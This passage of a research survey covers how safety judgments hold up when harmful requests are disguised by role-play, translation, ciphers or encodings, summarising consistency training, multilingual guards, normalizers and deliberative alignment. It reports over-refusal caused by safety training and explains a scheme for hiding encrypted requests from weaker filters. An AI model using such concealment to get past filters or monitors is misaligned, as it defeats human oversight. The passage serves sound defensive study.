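Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the altered prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is zero when the model is certain to write "About six minutes" despite the user's wrong guess. Researchers call this method bias-augmented consistency training because Chua and colleagues first used it to stop such hints from biasing a model's reasoning.

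Irpan's group added a version that trains on activations and uses no answer at all:

L_activation = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(T(x)) − h₀(x)‖²

Here, h₀(x) is the original model's activations on the plain question, which stay fixed, and h(T(x)) is the activations of the model being trained. The loss shrinks as the two become more alike. It applies only to the tokens that both prompts share at the end, here everything from "long should I boil" onward, because training on all positions was unstable.

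A preliminary test suggested this could work. When the researchers copied activations from plain questions into a small model's run on questions with a wrong hint, the share of answers that did not follow the hint rose from 49 to 86 percent.

Training on stored answers has a weakness, according to Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. A model can memorize the look of those answers and then do poorly on new prompts. In their "on-policy" version, the model in training writes its own answer to T(x). A frozen copy of the original model, which sees x instead, then scores every token of that answer:

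δₜ = log p(yₜ | T(x), y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model in training begins its answer with "Twenty", a word to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives 0.05. Then δ is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, and training makes "Twenty" less likely. If the model instead begins with "About", to which it gives 0.3 and the frozen copy gives 0.8, δ is about −1.0, and training makes "About" more likely. Training therefore corrects mistakes the model actually makes.

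### Fewer harmful answers, at a price

Irpan and colleagues tested the first two methods on wrappers, meaning text placed around a harmful request to make a model more willing to answer it. Their training wrappers included role-play, added opening and closing text, and long lists of harmless requests that contained a harmful one. They kept only requests that a model refused in plain form and answered when wrapped, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The tests mixed familiar wrappers with new ones. The harmless requests came from XSTest and from WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts imitate the style of wrapped harmful ones.

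| Model and training | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmless answered, XSTest | Harmless answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini, output | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini, activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma, output | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
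| Gemma, activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Training on output nearly eliminated Gemini's harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model then failed to answer 27 percent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from 2 percent. Training on activations prevented far fewer harmful answers but reduced helpfulness less. Combining the two did no better than training on output alone. The XSTest changes are uncertain because the test had only 86 prompts.

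The model over-refused because every training example ended in a refusal, which gave it no practice answering harmless requests in a wrapper. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of such answers, a common practice, would fix the problem, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation. Some milder training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

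Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests in role-play and fictional scenarios. On a fixed set of new prompts of the same kind, both the output method and their on-policy version cut harmful-response rates from 32–38 percent to about 4 percent or less. They then trained another model to rewrite requests until the defended model complied. The table shows harmful-response rates for these rewritten requests, and scores on math, graduate-level science and following instructions.

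| Model and training | Harmful answers | Math | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 95% | 89.2% | 40.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, output | 16.9% | 87.6% | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0% | 88.6% | 43.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 80.8% | 57.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, output | 12.0% | 57.4% | 16.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 59.2% | 37.9% | 76.2% |
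| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 94% | 90.6% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, output | 0% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0% | 88.4% | 57.6% | 62.1% |

The on-policy version held up better, although the paper's figures for the output method differ, with an average of 5 percent harmful answers in the text and 13 percent in the abstract. The loss of ability, described as "minimal" in the paper's title, is small mainly by comparison. Qwen3-8B lost more than 21 points in math, and all three models became noticeably worse at following instructions. After output training, gpt-oss-20b had a perfect safety score, but this means little because the model could barely do anything else.

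### Training on internal representations

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two other parts of a model. One method matches the activations inside the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The other matches attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If a role-play introduction diverts attention from the request, the attention loss trains the model to shift it back.

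Matching attention reduced Gemma 3 27B's harmful-response rate on ClearHarm from 49 to 24 percent but raised Qwen3-4B's from 6 to 27 percent. The output method, which had worked very well for Irpan's group on the same Gemma model, left Gemma at 51 percent, so its effect clearly depends on details of the training. Gautam's group trained on far fewer requests (164 for Gemma) and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may explain the difference.

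The researchers also looked at how each method changes a small Gemma model. The three methods that train on internal signals moved its activations in similar directions, while training on output moved them in a different one. Two models can thus learn to give consistent answers through different internal changes, which may not generalize equally well to new inputs.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the pathways relevant to safety and then train only those. They looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers, then linked neurons in neighboring layers that tend to be active together or where changing one changes the other. Some of these "safety pathways" appeared in both English and another language. When the researchers replaced the activity of the shared pathways in Qwen3-8B with its average on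 harmless requests, the harmful-response rate rose from 32.5 to 91.7 percent. The same change to an equal number of random pathways had almost no effect.

They next trained the models on translated harmful requests paired with safe answers, changing only the parameters tied to the safety pathways, which make up less than 1 percent of the total. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen pathways on the same data. The table gives average harmful-response rates on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests.

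| Model | Untrained | Random pathways | Safety pathways | Small set of added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

In Llama, training random pathways as a control produced about 85 percent of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from the training data rather than the choice of pathways. In Qwen, the choice of pathways accounted for nearly all of the improvement. General ability barely changed in either model.

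### From persuasive wrappers to other forms

The wrappers in the studies by Irpan, Han and Gautam leave the request in English, either word for word or in paraphrase. To resist them, a model must ignore the added text or recognize the request despite it. With a cipher, the model must first recover the request before it can respond as it would to the original. Irpan and colleagues do not list ciphers or mathematics among their training wrappers, and Han and colleagues state that they left out cipher-style prompts. Their results are therefore evidence about persuasive framing and do not show that consistency training works for ciphers, programs or formal mathematics.

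The activation loss would also be hard to extend to ciphers, because it compares the tokens that two prompts share at the end. A ciphered egg question and its plain version may share only an end-of-prompt marker. The output and on-policy losses don't need shared tokens, so a developer could apply them directly to a cipher if the model can read it.

Translation comes closer to this case, since it changes nearly every word.

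### Languages left out of training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, much as Han's group does. The model in training receives only a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher receives the same request along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The model in training learns to match the teacher's predictions, so nobody has to write safe answers in any language.

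The method weights each token by multiplying the teacher's certainty about the next token by one minus the probability that the model being trained (the student) assigns to the teacher's choice. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student assigns its choice a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the certainty is 0.3 and the probability is 0.7, the weight is 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on tokens where the teacher's certainty is high and the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's choice. These often include the words that begin a refusal.

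Qin and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The table gives failure rates on MultiJail for the version in which the model writes its own answers. Unreadable answers count as failures. "Fine-tuning" means ordinary training on ready-made safe answers.

| Language | In training? | Llama-3-8B, untrained | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, self-distillation | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen, self-distillation |
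|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 22.2% | 3.8% |
| Italian | No | 22.5% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Korean | No | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Thai | No | 10.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Vietnamese | No | 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Javanese | No | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
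| Swahili | No | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |

Self-distillation made Llama more cautious in all six languages left out of its training, including Swahili, where fine-tuning still failed on half the requests. It also kept Llama's average score on a multilingual knowledge test at 48.2 percent, while fine-tuning reduced it to 17.7 percent. Giving the teacher extra information helped only if the teacher still had to work out part of the answer itself. When the researchers showed it a finished refusal instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, Llama's knowledge score fell to 18.6 percent. They suspect that the model had learned a shortcut instead of learning to judge the requests.

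Miao and colleagues tested transfer more strictly by removing one language at a time and training Gemma-2-9B on the rest. The harmful-response rate on MultiJail in the excluded language fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent on average across five languages. In Korean it fell from 10.2 to 1.9 percent, but in Bengali only from 13.0 to 7.3 percent.

All three multilingual studies found transfer to languages left out of training, but the size of the effect varied. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and definitions of failure. Qin's group comes closest to a fair comparison of methods because it tested fine-tuning and self-distillation on the same model. Self-distillation had the largest advantage in the language where that model had been least safe.

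The small changes in exam scores are weak evidence that the training preserves helpfulness, because a model can answer every exam question correctly and still refuse a Swahili speaker who asks how to kill a Python process. Krasnodębska's and Qin's training examples were all harmful prompts. Only tests with matched harmless requests in each language can show whether such training teaches a model to recognize harm or to refuse requests because of their language.

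### When consistency spreads the wrong behavior

A model can be consistent without being safe. If it answers a harmful request in both English and Swahili, neither loss trains it to refuse. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model "consistently *unsafe*", which is why they trained only on requests that the model refused in plain form. That filter solves the problem for the harmful requests it catches, but it depends on people or classifiers that can tell good responses from bad ones.

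Qin's group found that training toward a bad target can make a model less safe. In one experiment on Qwen3-8B, they did not freeze the teacher. At each update, it moved 5 percent of the way toward the model in training, so errors in one could feed back into the other. The average failure rate on MultiJail rose from 21.7 percent before training to 35.5 percent, whereas training with a frozen teacher lowered it to 10.0 percent.

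A target that suits one problem can also be wrong for another, so training a model to be consistent under one alteration can make it less consistent under another. Gemma 3 27B tends to produce text that resembles distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Gautam and colleagues kept its replies calm with consistency training, but its harmful-response rate on ClearHarm rose from 49 to 87 percent, apparently because it had learned to keep cooperating under pressure. They also gave this model biographical facts about violent historical figures, which can lead a model to adopt those figures' views. The training raised the average safety score from 53 to 63 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 78 to 48 when they came after.

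In the version of self-distillation where Qwen3-8B learned from the teacher's answers, 63.8 percent of its Swahili responses still failed, but most of these were invalid (57.1 percent of all responses) rather than unsafe (6.7 percent). The model reasoned safely in English and then could not write a proper answer in Swahili. Consistency training had made it more cautious but had not improved its Swahili enough to answer.

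Training a model to refuse harmful requests in a cipher it cannot read could teach it to refuse any text in that cipher. Suppose developers train it on 1,000 such requests, each paired with a refusal. The model can learn only from the appearance of the text, and a rule such as "refuse anything that looks like this" brings the loss close to zero. Even a model that can read the cipher may learn that rule, because it is simpler than decoding and works on every training example.

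If the developers add 1,000 harmless ciphered requests, each paired with the model's normal answer, the shortcut of judging by appearance gets half of the examples wrong, so the model has to use the content to do better. These examples would bring two-sided invariance into training. This fits the result for Tülu 3, whose training data included harmless look-alikes and whose harm gap widened even when requests were encoded. But the method can work only if the model understands both kinds of request. Developers should therefore check first that the model understands a form and, if it doesn't, either teach it the form or leave the form out.

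### What a test on unseen forms must show

A fair test keeps an entire kind of re-expression out of training. Changing the key of a substitution cipher is a weak test if the model has trained on other keys. In a stronger test, the model trains on languages and role-play and is then tested on ciphers, or trains on ciphers and is then tested on formal mathematics. The requests must also be new, because a model that can decode a request may recognize it from training.

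The test needs harmful and harmless requests, before and after training. Suppose a model can read an unseen cipher, and its results come out in one of these ways:

| Illustrative result in the unseen cipher | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| After training, if caution transfers | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |
| After training, if the model refuses by appearance | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

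In the last case, the model refuses the most harmful requests but has the smallest harm gap.

A wider harm gap in the cipher might not be due to *consistency* training, because more safety training of any kind may improve judgments everywhere. A control model should therefore get the same number of extra safety examples in plaintext. Miao's random pathways show how much of an apparent success such a control can explain. If the harm gap in the cipher widens more than it does in the control model, while comprehension, plaintext judgments and general ability hold steady, the model has probably learned something that applies beyond the forms on its training list. Developers should repeat the test with several unseen forms, since success with a new cipher would still leave programs and mathematics untested.

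## Decoding a request before judging it

Safety training has to cover every form a request might take. Canonicalization tries to avoid this by converting each request into one standard form, such as plain English, before judging it. The judge then has to handle only plaintext, where safety training is strongest. Li's cipher experiments suggest this can help, since models that restated requests in English before answering gave far fewer harmful answers.

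### The procedure and how it fails

A system that decodes before judging works in four steps:

1. Detect that the request is in another form.
2. Recover its plain meaning.
3. Judge the plain version.
4. Return to the original request and, if it is acceptable, answer it as the user asked.

Only the judge uses the decoded text. If the model answered it instead of the original, a French speaker might get an English reply, and any decoding error would carry over into the answer.

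Suppose a programmer asks "How do I kill a Python process?" in a cipher that shifts each letter one place along the alphabet. The question is harmless, but a model can fail to detect the cipher, decode it incorrectly, or misjudge the decoded request.

| What happens | Text the judge receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every step works | How do I kill a Python process? | Harmless |
| Detection fails | Ipx ep J ljmm b Qzuipo qspdftt? | Harmless, because nothing in it looks alarming |
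| Decoding fails | How do I kill a python? | Harmful, because it seems to be about killing a snake |
| Judgment fails | How do I kill a Python process? | Harmful, because of the word "kill" |

A test that records only the final verdict would count the detection failure as a success, although a harmful request in the same cipher would also get through. The results also would not show whether decoding or judgment had failed, and the two need different fixes. Developers should therefore save the text that reaches the judge.

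Small error rates add up across the steps. If detection, decoding and judgment each succeed on 95 percent of requests, and their errors are independent, all three succeed on only about 86 percent (0.95³).

### Fixed rules

The simplest decoder is a normalizer, a program that rewrites text according to fixed rules. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one for agents that run commands on a computer. For example, the command `d=date; $d` stores the word "date" under the name `d`, then runs it to print the date. A filter that looks for `date` at the start of a line would miss this command. The normalizer replaces `$d` with `date` and adds the result to a list of versions to check.

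AgentTrust has nine kinds of rewrite. It keeps the original command along with every distinct rewritten version, checks them all against its rules, and acts on the most severe verdict:

severity(x) = max over v in {x} ∪ N(x) of s(v)

Here x is the original command, N(x) is the set of rewritten versions, and s(v) is the severity the rules assign to one version. If N(x) includes the plain command, the disguised command cannot get a milder verdict than the plain one. This one-sided invariance holds for every disguise the normalizer can undo. Adding another version to N(x) can make the verdict more severe but never milder.

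Checking each decoded version of a command adds another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless command produced ten versions, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a rule, the command would trigger at least one rule 9.6 percent of the time. The real increase should be smaller, because ordinary commands produce few distinct versions and those versions resemble one another.

Yang tested AgentTrust on 630 commands, of which 188 were safe, 98 moderately risky and 344 dangerous. It gave the right verdict on 96.7 percent of them, and on about 93 percent of the disguised ones. These figures probably overstate how well it handles new disguises, because when a test command exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the command in the test. Yang acknowledges that the result does not measure performance on unseen commands.

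The normalizer only rewrites text. It never runs a command to find out what it does, because that could cause the harm the normalizer is meant to prevent. It therefore fails to remove some disguises, and by default AgentTrust allows any command that matches no known risk. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (August 2026) found that a filter on outgoing data blocked data in every encoding its designers had anticipated but missed some data in other encodings.

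A defense's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how researchers count false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports an audit of its authors' own defense against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The defense's rule engine decodes seven common encodings and checks four versions of each input against 93 patterns. On its own, the engine flagged 6.05 percent of harmless inputs.

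A larger system by the same researchers can also refer an input to a person. Its false-alarm rate was 1.51 percent counting only outright blocks, and 11.70 percent counting referrals too. The 1.51 percent rate is lower than the rule engine's, but it depends on people reviewing 68.5 percent of all test inputs, most of them attacks.

The audit also found that the text around an input can change the verdict on it. About two-thirds of the test inputs were inside one of five fixed wrappers. When the researchers compared the same texts with and without a wrapper, the wrapper lowered the false alarm rate from 21.2 to 3.2 percent and raised the share of attacks detected from 86.0 to 98.0 percent. The wrapper alone was enough to tell whether an input in this test set was an attack, so high scores on the test set are weak evidence that a system recognizes attacks by their content.

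### Translation and multilingual guards

Fixed rules can undo a simple cipher but cannot translate a language such as Swahili. For requests in other languages, a developer can put a translation model in front of an English-language guard or apply a multilingual guard to the original text.

Translating a request before judging it makes sense only if guards judge worse in other languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested this in October with 19 guards that decide whether an agent's next action is safe. The test used 1,220 actions, each labeled safe or unsafe, and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's earlier steps and the proposed action stayed the same, so the correct verdict did not change.

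The table shows how results changed from English, in percentage points.

| Guard | German: safe actions blocked | German: unsafe actions caught | Amharic: safe actions blocked | Amharic: unsafe actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −3.1 | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −0.9 | −3.8 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.3 | 0.0 | +2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
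| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | 0.0 | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters became significantly worse at catching unsafe actions. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters more often blocked extra safe actions. ShieldAgent, a guard trained specifically for agents, blocked fewer safe actions after translation, but it was among the least stable, changing 12.1 percent of its verdicts in Swahili.

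Gemini returned the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request entirely, so it was apparently judging the actions without using the request. Its perfect stability across the five languages is therefore not evidence that it understands all of them. Ignoring the request works when an action is plainly unsafe, but some actions are acceptable only if the user asked for them.

These results suggest that a good translation into English would help the weaker guards. The researchers also reworded the English requests in six ways, from terse to casual. Beyond the small changes caused by adding a space, no rewording changed more than 1.4 percent of any general-purpose guard's verdicts. A faithful translation differs from an original English request in much the same way, so it should change few verdicts. However, the study did not test a system that translates first, and its rewordings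 had passed several checks.

A live system would have to rely on unchecked translations. Even with a strong model translating from English, Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to repair 4 of the 58 Amharic requests. They repaired only one of the 580 versions in German, French, Turkish and English. A bad translation can remove the harmful part of a request, or make a harmless one look harmful, as with the French idiom about a rabbit. Even a good translation can lose context. A guard that receives only "May I drive alone at 16?" cannot tell that the question came from a German speaker.

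Giving the guard the original text and the conversation along with the translation would preserve some of that context. Translating only part of the conversation may itself change the guard's verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that the extra changes in verdict occurred mainly where the agent's own notes restated the request in English, and they suggest that the guards were reacting to the mismatch between the two languages.

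Acting on the most severe verdict suits ciphers better than languages. If a system judged both a Swahili request and its English translation and acted on the harsher verdict, Swahili speakers would face two chances of a false alarm, while English speakers would face one. This violates two-sided invariance, which is the right standard for languages. A better approach is to reach a single verdict from all the text and ask the user a question if the translation is unclear.

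A multilingual guard judges a request without translating it first. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes four such models, with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, that detect threats to agents, such as requests for malicious code. Its main test has 63,431 requests in 133 languages, of which 29,474 are risky and 33,957 are harmless. Seven language models classified each candidate request as risky or harmless, and the researchers kept only those to which at least four models gave the same label.

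All four models scored at least 94 percent on F1, a measure that combines missed risks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of risky requests flagged, FP the number of harmless ones flagged, and FN the number of risky ones missed. A guard that flagged every request would score about 63 percent on this test.

The largest SingGuard model scored 91.3 percent on a second test, built from five public collections, but a guard that flagged everything would score about 81 percent because the test has 2,315 risky requests and only 1,120 harmless ones. The developers labeled the original requests in English and then had a model translate them into the other languages. If a translation lost the risky part of a request, its label would be wrong, so the test can have the same translation errors as a system that translates requests before judging them.

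The guard takes about 50 milliseconds in its fast mode, which is faster than running a translator and then a guard. But it reads one message at a time, so it cannot use earlier messages to work out what an ambiguous request means.

### The answering model's own reasoning

A reasoning model can decode a request, judge it and answer it within a single chain of thought. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced an influential way to train this. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to produce or rank training examples, so a model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and how to reason about them:

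1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety rules in its system prompt and record its reasoning and answers for a range of requests.
3. They remove the rules from these records and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. They let the model practice on more requests, while a second model that can read the rules scores its answers.

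In an OpenAI example, a user sent the company's o1 model a request in a simple cipher and told it not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request letter by letter, identified it as a request for help evading the police, and compared it with the rules. It then refused.

One transcript shows that a model can do this, but not how often. The announcement reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless questions from XSTest. It also claims "strong generalization" to unfamiliar situations, but gives no separate results for encoded or non-English requests. Mowshowitz adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the attacks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without this training. New attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might work better.

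This approach is attractive mainly because the decoder is exactly as capable as the model that answers, as safety-capability parity requires. A model that understands a request well enough to answer it can usually write it out in plain English. But it must still stop to judge the decoded request, and judge it correctly.

When a request is in another language, the language a model reasons in may matter too. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* points out that reasoning models learn to reason in the language of the prompt. If their examples of safety reasoning are all in English, they have to apply the rules to a Swahili prompt without having practiced safety reasoning in Swahili. Translating the examples could close this gap, though BlueDot calls its account an interpretation, not a proof.

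### Reasoning that is too thin

A model may mention safety briefly and then spend the rest of its reasoning on the task. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a small model's reasoning dealt with safety when Qwen3-1.7B was given harmful prompts at three levels of complexity. The first level states the request openly, the second uses indirect framing such as role-play, and the third includes encodings, unfinished code and multi-step tasks.

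| Complexity | Average reasoning length | Safety share when it refused | Safety share when it gave a harmful answer | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 371 tokens | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Indirect | 712 tokens | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Complex | 1,096 tokens | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

At every level, the model reasoned more about safety when it refused. As prompts became more complex, the share of safety reasoning fell and the harmful-response rate rose.

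The researchers explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a prompt mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones that dilute the sign of harm. They prove that, under their assumptions, the number of reasoning steps about safety must grow at least in proportion to k for the language model to refuse. A cipher loosely fits the mathematical model because decoding adds many steps unrelated to harm.

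The measurements do not show that more safety reasoning causes refusals. A model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about why, and Ri's group found that the first token of reasoning often predicts the outcome. The share of reasoning about safety can also fall because the rest of the reasoning grows. If refusals were about average length, the model wrote roughly 200 tokens about safety when it refused an open request and 270 when it refused a complex one.

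The same researchers then trained models to match the depth of their safety reasoning to the complexity of the prompt. The training rewarded sufficient analysis but not padding, and included harmless prompts so that the model would not learn to reason about safety only when a request looked harmful. On WildJailbreak, the harmful-response rate of one DeepSeek model fell from 68.7 to 5.6 percent. The training also rewarded refusals directly, so deeper reasoning may account for only part of the drop.

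### Reasoning that varies from one attempt to the next

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied small models that had learned safety reasoning from larger ones. They generated eight answers to each harmful request. For a significant share of the requests a model had failed on a single attempt, more than half of the eight answers were safe. Many of the unsafe answers still contained reasoning, so a chain of thought does not guarantee a sound judgment.

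This matters because a user can ask again. If a model gives a harmful answer 30 percent of the time, someone who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the attempts are independent.

Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers to behavior learned before safety training. When a model gave an unsafe answer, its activations stayed closer to those of the original model. As a safeguard, they generated several answers and chose the one whose activations were least like the original's. Averaged across their model combinations, this cut harmful-response rates by 28 to 35 percent on three tests. It also lowered scores by 7.6 percent in math and 11.4 percent in general knowledge, and it requires generating eight answers for every request.

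The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and all of them learned from another model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI had o1-style models produce their own. The results are therefore more a warning about copying safety reasoning into small models than a measure of how leading models behave. They also concern persuasive or disguised requests in general, so a test of decoding would need to record how often the reasoning recovers the plain request, and then how often the model judges that request correctly.

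### Prompts that a weaker filter cannot decode

Because a guard has to check every request, it usually runs with much less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make harmful prompts impossible to filter out. Their proof combines a way of hiding messages in ordinary text with a puzzle that takes a long time to solve.

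A language model writes by choosing at random among likely words. If "soft" and "runny" are equally likely in a question about eggs, a sender could let "soft" stand for 0 and "runny" for 1. Enough of these choices can encode a long message. If the sender first encrypts the message so that its digits look random, the text is as natural as any other text from that language model. A reader with the same language model can recover the digits from the sender's word choices.

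The key to the encrypted message is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The sender multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, picks a number r, and computes

key = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows only n, r and t must start with r and square it t times in a row, and more computers do not speed this up. The sender knows p and q and can take a shortcut.

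For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 55. Squaring ten times gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The sender can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40 and keep the remainder, 24. Computing 2²⁴ mod 55 also gives 16, but takes only five multiplications. In a real puzzle t is enormous, but the shortcut is still quick.

The rest of the argument is brief:

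1. The sender hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt.
2. The filter has time for far fewer than t squarings, so it cannot find the key. Without the key, the prompt looks like any harmless prompt.
3. The main model has time to solve the puzzle. It recovers the request and follows it.

The filter therefore blocks these harmful prompts at almost the same rate as the harmless prompts they imitate, so its harm gap is nearly zero.

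With more time, the filter would solve this puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove stronger results in which more time does not help, but in those the main model cooperates with the sender by sharing a secret key or publishing a key for others to use.

The researchers also considered filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on, as some forms of canonicalization do. Such a filter fails if the hidden message can survive its edits. They connect this to watermarking, where a mark hidden in text is meant to survive editing. A thorough rewrite might still destroy the message, because nobody has yet built a watermark that provably survives every edit that preserves meaning.

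A similar theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters that run longer than the model. In this theorem, the answer contains a hidden puzzle, and whether the answer is harmful depends on what the puzzle conceals. The researchers define harm through an imaginary judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The theorem therefore applies only to answers whose harm is very hard to compute, which excludes a clear set of dangerous instructions.

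### The cryptographic assumptions

Ball's main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The version above assumes that repeated squaring is slow for anyone who cannot factor n, the kind of number used in RSA encryption. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from a version of learning with errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. The theorems with cooperating models need only standard encryption to be secure. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but most of modern cryptography relies on similar ones.

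Ball and colleagues note that quantum algorithms break the RSA version, while learning with errors may be secure against quantum computers. A filter that runs on ordinary hardware cannot use those algorithms, so they do not weaken the theorem for today's filters.

### What a worst-case theorem says about ordinary filters

Ball and colleagues prove that some model and some prompts exist for which every fast filter outside the model fails, so such filters cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that safety cannot come from external filters and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The proof does not estimate how often real filters fail, and it is consistent with a filter that stops 99 percent of the harmful requests people actually send.

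The model in the proof is also unusual because it searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys whatever it finds. The researchers admit that this behavior may be "contrived", but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. A developer who trusts the main model could train it to judge the recovered request before acting, which the model in the proof never does.

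The difference in computing power exists even without puzzles. An agent that can run programs may spend an hour working out what a file means, while a guard like SingGuard spends 50 milliseconds on it. A practical response is to check again using the plain text the agent recovered. The second check only has to judge the request, because the more capable system has already decoded it.

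## Judging the answer instead of the request

A system that judges the answer does not have to decode the request. A harmful request may be written in cipher, Yoruba or formal notation, but if the model replies in plain English, a guard model can read the reply and block it. The answer is also better evidence than the request, because a judge that reads only requests has to predict what the model will write. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, a reply about stopping a program shows that the question was harmless. If the model misreads a ciphered request and writes nonsense, the reply does not need to be blocked.

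Judging the answer works only if the judge can understand it. Li's group taught its models to reply in cipher, and a guard that can't read the cipher would let those replies through. An undisguised answer can also be unclear. For example, a cooking app that accepts only a number of minutes might receive "6", which means nothing without the question.

### Everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues proved that a filter that reads only the answer has a more fundamental problem than unfamiliar ciphers. Under their definition of invariance, a forbidden text stays forbidden after any transformation the recipient can reverse. Their theorem covers filters that have no information about which transformations the user can reverse.

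Four strings are enough to prove it. Suppose the model in a quiz app can write only "six", "ten", "cat" or "hat". The answer to the current question is "six", so the filter must block "six" and may allow the other three.

1. The user and the model agree to swap "six" and "cat" and leave the other words alone. Swapping twice restores every word, so the transformation is invertible.
2. Instead of "six", the model writes "cat". The user swaps it back and learns the answer.
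3. The filter receives only "cat", which could be the plain word or a disguised "six". Because the user may know the swap, the definition requires the filter to block "cat".
4. Swapping "six" with "ten" rules out "ten" in the same way, and swapping "six" with "hat" rules out "hat".

The filter must now block all four words. If no word had been forbidden to begin with, it would allow all four. The argument works for any finite set with at least one forbidden and one permitted text, because some invertible transformation swaps the two. Unlike Rice's theorem, this theorem applies directly to real models, because their answers have limited length.

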